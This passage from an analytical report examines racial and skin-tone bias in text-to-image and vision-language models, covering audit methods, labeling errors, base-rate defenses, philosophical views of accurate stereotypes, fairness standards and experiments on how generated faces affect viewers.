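Mucher and colleagues had a legal reason for choosing places, jobs and surnames. In 2023 the US Supreme Court called racial balancing, or adjusting representation to mirror the surrounding community, "patently unconstitutional". A public school district that required an AI company to meet racial targets might violate this rule, and might also violate the company's right to free speech by forcing it to convey a message.

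Discrimination law offers a way around the problem. Courts and agencies have long accepted evidence based on variables that correlate with race without naming it. An employer's bias against "ethnic" names can indicate discrimination by national origin, and refusing mortgages by neighborhood can indicate racial discrimination. An audit built on such variables reports how a generator treats them and lets the school district decide what to do. The researchers compare such an audit to factual disclosures about algorithms, which US courts have treated more leniently than requirements to give an opinion on harmful content.

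The audit assigns a race to every generated face. The justification given is that the Constitution restricts classifying people to hand out benefits or burdens, but an investigator may classify them to detect discrimination. That seems reasonable, especially since the faces are not of real people, but it relies on an analogy to cases about hiring, housing and voting.

"American" would fit the same scheme, because the word doesn't mention race and the census supplies a reference distribution. Adding it would take only 100 more pictures per model. A full run of the team's online tool, the University of Virginia's *Audit Image Generators for Racial and Skin Tone Bias*, already generates 15,000.

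### Skin tone

Racial shares can look right even if a generator gives everyone in a group the same light skin. The audit therefore measured skin color too. A program found the skin in each picture, averaged its color and converted the average to CIELAB, a color system designed to match human vision. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white), a* runs from green to red, and b* from blue to yellow. The hue angle combines the last two:

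hue angle = arctan(b* / a*)

In *Beyond Skin Tone*, Thong, Joniak and Xiang (2023) introduced a measure of skin color that combines lightness with hue angle, because a scale from light to dark misses differences between redder and yellower skin. A higher hue angle means yellower skin. Skin with an a* of 12 and a b* of 18, for example, has a hue angle of about 56 degrees. Wilson and colleagues later applied this measure to generated faces, avoiding fixed scales partly because some of them represent darker skin poorly.

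Faces that Gemini classified as Black had an average skin lightness of 31.5 in Stable Diffusion, 48.0 in Flux and 50.1 in Imagen. Imagen also produced the lightest-skinned Asian and Hispanic people, and its skin tones were the least varied overall. Stable Diffusion had the most varied skin tones, although its racial mix was the furthest from the census. In Flux, Black people tended to have lighter skin when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or surname, but lightness was not significantly related to the job's typical pay.

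The census doesn't record skin color, so we have no population distribution to compare these measurements with. We can say that Imagen generates Black people with lighter skin than Stable Diffusion does, but not which model's images are closer to the skin tones of Black Americans.

Lighting is the main source of error. Balestrio cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background moved a person's apparent skin tone by more than one step on the ten-step Monk scale. To reduce this error, Balestrio estimated the color of the light from the brightest part of the background, excluding the face so that warm skin wouldn't be mistaken for warm light. Mucher and colleagues asked for plain ID photographs but describe no such correction. Comparisons between models are the most vulnerable to this error, because each model may have its own style of lighting. Still, the gap of almost 19 points between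 Stable Diffusion and Imagen is probably too large for lighting to explain entirely.

### How alike the faces are

The audit's last measure is how much the people in a group resemble one another. It builds on *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), by AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki. For each group, the measure is the average cosine similarity between the group's pictures minus their average similarity to pictures of other groups. The researchers calculated it with both CLIP embeddings, which reflect the whole picture, and face-recognition embeddings, which reflect facial features.

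In all three models, the generated images of Black people resembled one another more than those of other groups did. The effect was strongest in Flux, where the similarity between faces was 0.110 higher within the group than outside it. For Asian people, the gap was larger for whole pictures than for faces (0.106 against 0.083 in Imagen), so the similarity may come more from the style of the picture.

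Stable Diffusion produced the most varied skin tones but the most similar faces, which suggests that skin color is easier to vary than facial features. Its images of a "person from Oakland" and a "person from Queens" could look nearly identical, with a facial similarity of 0.838 in one pair.

Part of the measured similarity among generated Black faces could come from the face-recognition program used to measure it. Balestrio notes that a US government test found very large differences between demographic groups in how often face-recognition systems mistake one person for another. A program that confuses real Black people with one another more often would also give generated Black faces higher similarity scores. Running the same measure on photographs of real people, such as the Chicago Face Database portraits, would show how much of the gap between groups comes from the program.

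### Errors in perceived race

All the racial shares above depend on how a person or model labels each face. To check Gemini's labels, two members of the Virginia team labeled 300 of the pictures. Cohen's kappa was 0.786 between the two of them and averaged 0.715 between each of them and Gemini. For the Hispanic category, a similar measure of agreement among all three raters was only 0.463. When the raters disagreed about whether someone was Hispanic, the other label was White in 59% of cases and Asian in 33%.

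Gemini was more likely than the two human raters to label a person Hispanic, often when the raters saw a White person. In the invented example at the start of this section, relabeling ten people from White to Hispanic would cut the distance from 0.32 to 0.22. The human raters might therefore have counted even more White people in Flux's and Imagen's pictures than the audit reports. Gemini's errors could also explain part of Imagen's apparent surplus of Hispanic people for US places.

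Other classifiers make different mistakes. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that one model labeled most Latino and Southeast Asian faces East Asian, while a closely related one tended to label them Indian or White. When Girrbach and colleagues used three models to label possible training examples for their classifier, the models agreed on "Black" in 335,004 cases but on "Latino" in only 26,809.

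Wei and colleagues merged Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern people into "Others" to avoid unreliable categories. In their test, 19 human raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused the three merged groups. Merging makes the labels more reliable but prevents a separate count of Latino people, the second-largest group in the American population.

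Better classifiers can't remove the difficulty altogether, because appearance doesn't determine how people identify. In *What is socially constructed about race?*, Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026) showed students in three countries portraits from the Chicago Face Database and asked them to choose a race for each.

| Viewers | White | Asian | Black | Latino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 93% | 92% | 81% | 52% |
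| Sweden | 97% | 93% | 78% | 47% |
| Japan | 96% | 87% | 55% | 33% |

The figures measure how often the viewers' choice matched the race the person had reported. American viewers labeled roughly a quarter of the Latino faces Middle Eastern and another quarter mixed. Only 21 of the students were American, and offering "Middle Eastern" and "mixed" as answers probably lowered agreement. But the researchers left out faces that earlier raters considered atypical of their group, so agreement could be even lower for a random selection of Latino Americans.

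Even a perfectly representative set of pictures would therefore appear not to match the census. If 20 of 100 generated Americans were modeled on Latino people and viewers recognized only 52% of them as Latino, the measured share would be about 10%. That error alone would add as much as 0.10 to the distance. A fairer comparison would use the same classifier to label photographs of a representative sample of real Americans, so that its mistakes affected both sets of pictures.

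These labeling errors matter much less for the shortage of Black faces. A US health survey cited in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* found 96% agreement between self-reported and observed race for Black respondents and 98% for White ones. Correcting for mislabeling could not plausibly bring Imagen's 1% close to the real shares in majority-Black cities.

### Drawing in proportion or drawing the likeliest face

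If 58% of Americans are White, White is the best single guess for the race of a randomly chosen American. A generator that samples in proportion to the population would draw White people 58% of the time. One that always draws the most likely race would draw only White people, and its distance from the reference would be 0.42.

The second generator looks better when its pictures are judged one at a time. If each picture is paired with a randomly chosen American, the races match 58% of the time, compared with only about 40% for the proportional generator (0.58² + 0.12² + 0.06² + 0.20² + 0.04²). Developers who reward a system for making each picture as typical as possible could therefore move it away from the population's mix, even if it had learned that mix exactly.

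A long enough series of pictures can show whether a model depicts Americans in proportion to the population or makes nearly all of them White. If each picture were an independent draw from a population that is 58% White, the chance of four White people in a row would be 0.58⁴, or 11%, so a user who gets four has little reason for suspicion. The chance of twenty in a row would be 0.58²⁰, or about one in 54,000. At the 96.9% White share that Balestrio measured in GPT Image 1.5 for prompts such as "a person", more than half of all sets of twenty would be entirely White. The White majority in the United States can explain why most pictures of Americans show White people, but not why nearly all of them would.

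The comparison has to be made prompt by prompt. Suppose two towns are each half White and half Black, and a generator draws only White people for one and only Black people for the other. Its pictures as a whole match the combined population, but the distance between pictures and population is 0.5 for each town. The Virginia audit calculates a distance for every prompt before averaging, so opposite errors like these don't cancel out.

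Speeding up an image generator can push it towards the most likely face. In distillation, developers train a fast "student" to imitate a slower "teacher", so that it makes a picture in perhaps four steps instead of dozens. One common method penalizes the student for making pictures that the teacher would rarely make, but doesn't directly penalize it for leaving out pictures that the teacher does make. If the teacher drew people in proportion to the invented reference and the student drew only White people, the method's idealized penalty would be log(1/0.58), or about 0.54. The reverse version of the formula, which penalizes omissions, would give an infinite penalty. An exact copy of the teacher would still score best under either version, but under the common method, a student that can't copy the teacher exactly receives only a small penalty for dropping the rarer groups.

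Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Step Bias Restores Lost Diversity in Diffusion Model Distillation*, measured how varied the pictures from distilled models, or "students", were when the prompt stayed the same. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the student's pictures were about 20% less varied than the teacher's. When the teacher handled the first stage of each picture and the student did the rest, variety rose above the teacher's level. The student could still produce varied pictures, but its first step had sent different starting noise towards similar results. Tang and colleagues measured general visual variety, not race, so the effect on racial shares is untested. It could matter for the Virginia audit because Flux Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo are both distilled models.

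Imagen underrepresented Black people in majority-Black cities. A generator that always drew the most likely face for each prompt, with accurate knowledge of each place, would overrepresent them in those cities and draw only Black people for Baltimore. Favoring the most likely face therefore can't explain Imagen's results, and its default towards White faces must be strong enough to outweigh what the place name implies.

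## Whether the association is a bias or an accurate reflection

Someone who calls the association between "American" and White accurate could mean that it matches the population, the captioned pictures on the web, people's beliefs about who is typical, or what the user had in mind. A model can match one of these without matching the others, and generating images with a racial mix far from the census is a fault only if the model ought to match the census.

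### Four kinds of accuracy

A generator could be accurate by drawing White people at their share of US residents, which is between 56% and 72% depending on the count. It could also be accurate by matching its training pictures. In the invented example of uneven captions, a generator could match those pictures exactly and still draw White Americans at a rate far above their share of the population.

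A model can also accurately reflect people's beliefs. The Stanford students who rated US-born Asian men as less American than US-born White men weren't estimating a population share, so census data couldn't prove them right. A model that learned the same ranking would accurately reflect a human bias. On this reading the two sides don't disagree, since Wolfe and Caliskan argue that the models reflect people's biases.

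Users want different images for different jobs. An illustrator of a Japanese textbook may want a person whom pupils recognize at a glance as American, while an advertiser in Houston may want someone who looks like a local customer. Both could type the same prompt. Auditors count faces but rarely ask users what they wanted, so there is little evidence on how well the images match what users want.

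Whether the association counts as a bias or an accurate reflection depends heavily on the standard used to judge it, as one comparison shows. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki generated 10,000 pictures of "a person" with Stable Diffusion XL and classified the faces. They also classified 88,714 faces from LAION-5B, the dataset behind the model.

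The generated people were 47% White, compared with 63% of the people in the training pictures from LAION, so the model had not simply copied its data. Of the generated people, 33% were Black, 5% Indian and 3% from other Asian groups. Compared with the US population, Black people are overrepresented and Asian people, who include Indians in US statistics, appear at about the right rate. Compared with the world population, Asian people are almost missing. The comparison with LAION is only approximate, because the researchers chose training pictures whose captions contained any of five words, such as "woman" or "child", while the prompt used only "person".

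### The case for accuracy

White people are a majority in every official count of the US population given earlier, so a White face is the best single guess for an American when nothing else is known about them.

Models of this kind also learn real facts about society. Wolfe and Caliskan cite a 2017 study of word embeddings in which the association between a job's name and female words tracked the share of women in that job (a correlation of 0.88). In their own ranking task, CLIP's matches followed the demographics of US states. Social scientists have used embeddings to study changes in class and political bias over decades, which would make little sense if the embeddings contained only errors.

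The psychologist Lee Jussim argues that stereotypes in general are often accurate. *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects*, a post on the site of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that more than 50 studies have tested the accuracy of stereotypes, including national ones. It compares their results with a review in which fewer than 5% of social psychology effects exceeded a correlation of 0.50. *Why Did a Major Paper Ignore Evidence About Gender Stereotypes?*, published in Nautilus, judges accuracy by whether beliefs about a group match what the group is actually like, as shown by sources such as census reports.

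Pictures that reflect the country's actual demographics are valuable. A student abroad who learns about the United States from generated pictures would be misled if they didn't show a White majority. People who care about inequality also have a reason to want accuracy. Only 5% of US lawyers are Black, according to the American Bar Association figure cited in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, and a generator that drew lawyers of every race equally often would hide that underrepresentation.

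Jussim's argument is about people's beliefs, though, and no prominent researcher seems to have defended the association between "American" and White in image models. Correlation is also a weak test of exaggeration. If three jobs are 40%, 50% and 60% White and someone believes the figures are 20%, 50% and 80%, the correlation is a perfect 1, even though the believed gap between the first and last jobs is 60 points instead of 20.

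In their reply, the psychologists Bian and Cimpian distinguish statistical beliefs, such as "58% of Americans are White", from generic ones, such as "Americans are White", which mention no quantity. They are skeptical that social judgments are rational on either reading. Population data can directly confirm the statistical belief. The generic belief is closer to what the timed tests and the "American" ratings measured, and it's much less clear what would make it accurate.

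### The case for bias

The simplest argument for calling the association a bias is that models exaggerate real demographics. Bianchi and colleagues call this stereotype amplification, and their clearest example was software developers, whom Stable Diffusion depicted as almost entirely White. An accurate model would have shown a smaller White majority.

An experiment on sad and happy faces suggests why a model might exaggerate a bias in its training data. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had 50 people judge whether the average expression in arrays of 12 faces was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers labeled arrays "more sad" 65% of the time.

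The researchers then trained the classifier on two artificial sets of answers, each with a tilt of three points towards "sad". The classifier's tilt stayed at three points when the answers were otherwise correct, but it called every array "sad" when they were otherwise random. Because nothing in the pictures predicted the random answers, the classifier could do no better than always choose the slightly more common one.

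Citizenship is a similar problem because a face doesn't show it. If nothing in a portrait except race helps a model tell Americans from other people, even a modest racial difference in the training labels could lead the model to decide almost entirely by race. The experiment used a classifier, not a text-to-image model, so it supports this explanation of BLIP's answers better than any explanation of generated faces.

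Another criticism is that the models treat one group as the norm. Ghosh and Caliskan found that Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" were most similar to its pictures of people from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and less similar to its pictures of people from Africa (0.43) and Asia (0.41). Asia has more than 60% of the world's population, so population size can't explain this pattern, although the English captions in the training data might.

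Wolfe and Caliskan connect this with research by the psychologist Michael Wenzel and colleagues. Members of an ethnocentric group tend to project their own traits onto a larger category they value, and then to see other groups' differences as defects. White Americans could in this way come to be treated as the standard for Americans, and not only as the most common kind.

The last objection is that a rule can be accurate overall while all of its errors fall on one group. A program that called everyone in the United States American except Asian people would be right about roughly 93% of citizens and wrong about every Asian American citizen, a group whose members already report being taken for foreigners.

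The amount of practical harm depends on where such models are used. Wolfe and Caliskan cite the use of computer vision at US borders and an Internal Revenue Service plan to require face recognition for online accounts, which the agency dropped after public protest. They acknowledge that most systems in use at the time, unlike CLIP or BLIP, relied on a fixed list of classes, and their concern was about future systems.

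### BLIP's answers and the base rates

A base rate is how common something is before considering a particular case. In a classroom example from the Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization*, a personality sketch of a man named Steve is 20 times as likely to fit a librarian as a farmer, but Steve is still more than twice as likely to be a farmer, which means farmers must outnumber librarians by more than 40 to 1. One student accepted the arithmetic but asked whether it was wrong to reason about Steve from a stereotype at all.

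BLIP classified almost none of the Asian people in its set of portraits as American, and base rates might justify this. If a portrait could come from anywhere in the world, "not American" is a very good guess for an Asian face. But this defense holds only if base rates also explain BLIP's results for the other groups.

| Group | Americans | People worldwide | American share of the group | BLIP's "yes" answers |
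|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 192 million | 0.9 billion | 21% | 96.7% |
| Latino | 70 million | 0.73 billion | 10% | 61.1% |
| Black | 46 million | 1.4 billion | 3% | 68.5% |
| Asian | 24 million | 4.9 billion | 0.5% | 2.8% |

The American figures are the Census Bureau's 2025 shares multiplied by 341.8 million residents, and the White group excludes Hispanic people. The worldwide figures are rough. The White figure uses Wei and colleagues' estimate of 11%, and the Asian figure is 60% of a world population of about 8.2 billion. The other two are approximate totals for sub-Saharan Africa and Latin America, plus people of those origins living elsewhere. An error of a third in any of these would not change the conclusion.

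The White row also shows that the 192 million White Americans make up 56% of all Americans but only 21% of all White people.

By these figures, "no" is the more likely answer for every group, so someone who knew only the world's population and always gave the more likely answer would never say "yes". Someone who said "yes" in proportion to the odds would do so for about a fifth of the White faces. On this basis, BLIP's rate of "yes" answers looks reasonable for Asian faces but is far too high for White and Black faces.

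The portraits came from the United States, where base rates would favor "yes" for every group, because most Asian residents are citizens too. BLIP's answers match neither these base rates nor worldwide ones. They seem to combine a worldwide standard for Asian faces with an American one for everybody else.

A defender could also reply that BLIP's training pictures come from the English-language web, which shows Americans much more often than their share of the world's population would suggest. Suppose each American appears in such pictures k times as often as each non-American. "Yes" then becomes the likelier answer once k passes about 4 for White faces, 9 for Latino faces, 29 for Black faces and 200 for Asian faces. If k were 50, a perfectly informed guesser would say "yes" for White, Latino and Black faces and "no" for Asian faces, which matches BLIP's majority answer for each group.

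This is the best statistical defense of BLIP, and it can explain the sharp break between Asian faces and the rest without attributing to the model any belief about who belongs. But it requires Americans to make up more than half of everyone pictured. Their share would be about 69% at a k of 50, and 56% even at 29, the minimum needed for Black faces. In the English captions that Basu and colleagues examined, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for only 48% of the pictures with an identifiable place. Those pictures showed things such as houses and flags, so the figure for people could be higher.

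Anyone who makes this reply also gives up the original claim. They concede that BLIP's answers don't match the population of the world or of the United States, and instead defend the model as accurate about web pictures.

Even a well-founded guess about whether the person in a portrait is American may be the wrong thing to tell someone. If calling an American a foreigner is ten times as bad as calling a foreigner an American, answering "no" is justified only when the chance that the person is American is below about 9%. Answering that a portrait doesn't show nationality avoids both mistakes.

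### Philosophers on accurate stereotypes

The philosopher Erin Beeghly rejects what she calls the falsity hypothesis, the common assumption that a true generalization can't be a stereotype. Her *What's Wrong with Stereotypes?* begins with *Nguyen v. INS* (2001), a Supreme Court case about citizenship. US law made it harder for an unmarried American father than for an unmarried American mother to pass citizenship to a child born abroad, and the government defended the rule by saying that mothers are more likely to bond with the child.

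The majority upheld the law. Justice Kennedy wrote that the generalization about mothers was "not a stereotype" because he thought it was true and reasonable. Justice O'Connor replied in dissent that a stereotype may hold "for many, even most, individuals" and still be an unacceptable basis for a law. Beeghly sides with O'Connor. If stereotypes had to be false, anyone accused of discrimination could defend themselves by citing a statistic that supports the generalization.

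Whether "Americans are White" is true depends on how one reads generic sentences, which make a claim about a group without a word like "all" or "most". Beeghly describes several theories, including Ariel Cohen's, on which some generics are true if at least half of the group has the trait, and others are true if the group has it more often than outsiders do. "Americans are White" passes both tests. "White people are American" fails the first, because only about a fifth of White people are American, but passes the second.

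Other philosophers hold that a generic sentence is true if normal members of the group have the trait in normal circumstances. On that theory, "Americans are White" implies that an Asian American is not a normal American. A census majority makes the sentence true on Cohen's reading but doesn't support it on this one. Viewers can't tell from a picture which reading to adopt, so a generator can draw a statistically likely face and still leave the impression that other Americans are exceptions.

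Sally Haslanger, whom Beeghly discusses at length, argues that a true stereotype can still suggest something false. "Women are submissive" might be true in a society where men dominate, but saying it suggests that women are submissive by nature. The White majority in the United States likewise has a history, including laws about who could immigrate and become a citizen, and the association between "American" and White leaves that history out.

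Beeghly objects that people explain group differences in many ways, often by upbringing and opportunity, so a speaker who uses a stereotype doesn't necessarily convey anything about the group's nature. The objection seems even stronger for generated pictures, which come with no explanation.

Lawrence Blum considers falsity a necessary part of what makes stereotypes objectionable, but Jussim thinks most stereotypes, apart from political ones, are moderately to highly accurate. Beeghly leaves open how many are false. She defines stereotypes by their function, as controlling ideas or images of social groups that help to regulate society. A White default for "American" could fit that definition whether or not it is accurate, if it affects who gets treated as belonging.

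*Beyond accuracy* (Munton, 2019) argues that an accurate statistic can still mislead someone who applies it to cases it doesn't cover, a flaw that doesn't depend on politics. Munton uses "projectability" for the range of cases to which a statistic properly extends. Most Americans are White, but that statistic doesn't extend to Americans under 30, most of whom now identify with another group, or to a particular city. A generator that produces the same typical face for "an American toddler" and "an American retiree" makes this mistake even if the overall share of White people in its images matches the population.

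Munton places the flaw in the belief itself, which carries an unstated and mistaken assumption about where the statistic applies, and this assumption leads to the bad inferences. Even someone who knows exactly where a statistic applies faces other difficulties. *Stereotypes, Epistemic Dilemmas and Epistemic Dispositions* points out that a stereotype presents a dilemma when it reflects a real difference in how common a trait is, whereas a false stereotype is simply a poor route to knowledge. Ignoring the base rates for an unlabeled Asian face throws away information, but a person who always follows them will misjudge every Asian American they meet. Puddifoot (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Beeghly's later book finds the wrongs of stereotyping to be "many and diverse", which suggests that no single test, including accuracy, will separate the acceptable generalizations from the rest.

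### Choosing a standard

People can agree that an image generator should be fair when prompted for "an American person" and still disagree about which faces it should draw. The Virginia audit deliberately does not define what an unbiased model would be.

| Standard | Result for "an American person" | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Census shares | About 56% White, 20% Hispanic, 12% Black and 6% Asian | Reproduces existing inequality once the prompt adds a job |
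| Equal shares | The same share for every listed group | The result depends on how someone draws up the list |
| Local shares | The mix where the user lives | "American" refers to the same country wherever the user is |
| An aspirational mix | Whatever mix the chooser hopes to see | Someone has to choose, and real gaps disappear from view |
| The user's choice | Whatever the user asks for | Most users will probably keep the default |

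Census shares are easy to justify for the bare prompt "American", which refers to the population the census describes, but harder to justify for "an American lawyer". The Virginia researchers imagine a third grader who asks her school's AI system for a lawyer six times, gets a White man each time and concludes that lawyers don't look like her. A generator that followed the real figures would show her a Black lawyer in only one in every 20 pictures. The researchers ask whether a model should show the profession as it is or a future with more equal representation, and argue that even accurate pictures can reinforce stereotypes.

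AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki call equal shares "perhaps the most intuitive" target. They made a version of Stable Diffusion XL with 12 sets of adjusted weights, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and a program picks a set at random for each picture. Each race then gets about 17% of the pictures. Asian and Indian are separate groups, so together they get a third. With only four groups (White, Black, Asian and Latino), Asian people of every origin would get a quarter, even though the American population would be the same.

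The same researchers tried a second method, in which GPT-4 adds a random race to prompts that don't specify one. They instruct GPT-4 to answer a single yes-or-no question, whether the text includes "any country, nationality, or race or ethnicity". The answer for "an American doctor" would be "yes", just as it would be for "a Black doctor". If the program then treats the race as already specified, as the question suggests, it would not add one to "an American doctor", and a tool built to remove racial stereotypes would be using nationality as a stand-in for race.

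Matching images to the demographics of the user's area, which OpenAI eventually wanted for prompts such as "a doctor", suits a school district that wants pupils to see their own community. For "an American person", however, this approach would give a user in Tokyo mostly Japanese faces, which doesn't fit the meaning of the prompt. Within the United States, it would show users mostly the demographic groups that live in their own neighborhood.

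An aspirational mix has the opposite weakness to the census. It can widen a child's idea of who becomes a lawyer, but it can't also show her that few lawyers are Black. Such a mix can also fail badly when a prompt calls for particular people, which led Google to suspend Gemini's generation of images of people.

Letting users choose the mix accommodates their different goals, and the adjustable version of Stable Diffusion XL accepts any target. The model still needs a default, because few people who want one picture of an American will specify a distribution. Census shares that users can change seem the most defensible default for "American" alone. For prompts that add a job or a trait, the choice depends on whether the picture is meant to inform or to encourage, which only the user knows.

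### Experiments on viewers

The dispute matters more if generated faces affect the people who see them. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki tested whether they do in four preregistered experiments with US residents. Participants looked at six generated pictures, described each person, and estimated a percentage. Separate groups of 135 people answered the same questions without seeing any pictures.

The first experiment asked about chefs, dietitians and journalists. Some participants saw pictures of six White people, some saw one person from each of six races, and some saw no pictures. Compared with those who saw no pictures, participants who saw the varied set gave lower estimates of the White share of the profession in the United States, but those who saw only White people did not give significantly higher ones. According to the paper's abstract, non-inclusive pictures increase people's racial and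 gender biases. The estimates of the White share did not show this, possibly because participants already pictured these workers as mostly White.

In the other three experiments, pictures shifted estimates in both directions. All-male pictures of accountants, mathematicians and tailors raised estimates of the share of men in those jobs. Pictures of Middle Eastern men who all had beards raised estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have them, and pictures of women who all wore head coverings likewise raised estimates for head coverings. More varied pictures lowered the estimates. Attributing the pictures to AI rather than to an artist made no significant difference.

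The researchers count a lower estimate of the White share of journalists as less bias, but a lower estimate is not necessarily more accurate. If people's estimates were already at or below the true figure, the varied pictures made them less accurate. Participants also state the race of each person just before they estimate a racial share, which makes the purpose of the study fairly easy to guess.

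Glickman and Sharot found that pictures of mostly White people can also change judgments. They asked Stable Diffusion for headshots of a financial manager, and 85% of the results were White men. One hundred people then repeatedly chose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. The faces came from the Chicago Face Database and showed a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Black and Asian). Between two rounds of choices, participants saw the generated headshots three at a time for 1.5 seconds.

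Participants picked the White man 32.4% of the time before seeing the headshots and 38.2% afterwards. A control group that saw abstract patterns did so 28.4% of the time before and 27.3% afterwards. The difference between the two groups' changes was moderate (d = 0.46), and the result held up in a follow-up experiment. However, participants made the second round of choices soon after seeing the headshots, and Glickman and Sharot did not test how long the effect lasts.

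The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. People estimating a national percentage draw on what they know about the country, but people choosing between faces can pick whichever one comes to mind most easily. If the same is true of nationality, seeing many images of White "Americans" might make an Asian American look less American to viewers without changing what they know about the population.

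The larger worry is that a model's bias may feed back into people's judgments and into later models. In the experiment with sad and happy faces, new participants who saw the biased classifier's answers became more biased themselves, calling 49.9% of the arrays sad at first and 61.4% in the last block of trials. Participants who saw other people's answers instead did not become more biased. Generated pictures of Americans also end up on the web with captions, where developers may collect them to train the next model. No experiment has yet tracked how models depict "American" through repeated rounds of such training, or tested whether pictures made from the word change whom viewers consider American.

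### Where the two sides predict different results

Counting the faces generated for "an American person" won't settle the dispute unless the share of White faces is close to 100%, because a lower but still high share fits both accounts. Other tests distinguish the accounts better. The table compares a model that follows population statistics with one that treats White people as the standard Americans.

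| Test | Model that follows the population | Model that treats White as the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Generate "an American child" and "an American retiree" | The children are clearly less often White | Both are nearly always White |
| Generate "an American" and "a resident of the United States" | Nearly the same racial mix | More White faces for "an American" |
| Ask whether one White face is American, then Canadian, German and Australian | The probabilities add up to no more than about 1 | "American" gets a high probability however likely the others are |
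| Ask whether people are American when the photograph shows each of them taking the US oath of citizenship | The gap between groups disappears | Asian faces still get fewer "yes" answers |

The second test needs a correction for residents who aren't citizens, since they are more often Asian or Latino than citizens are. The third test could also detect a model that links White faces with Western countries in general. Such a model would assign a high probability to all four nationalities, and these probabilities would add up to far more than 1.

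The oath test is the most decisive because it rules out the strongest defense of BLIP's answers, which is that most Asian people in the world aren't American. That fact is irrelevant to someone who is visibly becoming a citizen, so base rates could not explain why a model was still less likely to label the Asian faces American. Stanford students have already failed a version of this test. They knew that the men in the photographs were born in the United States and still rated the Asian men as less American.
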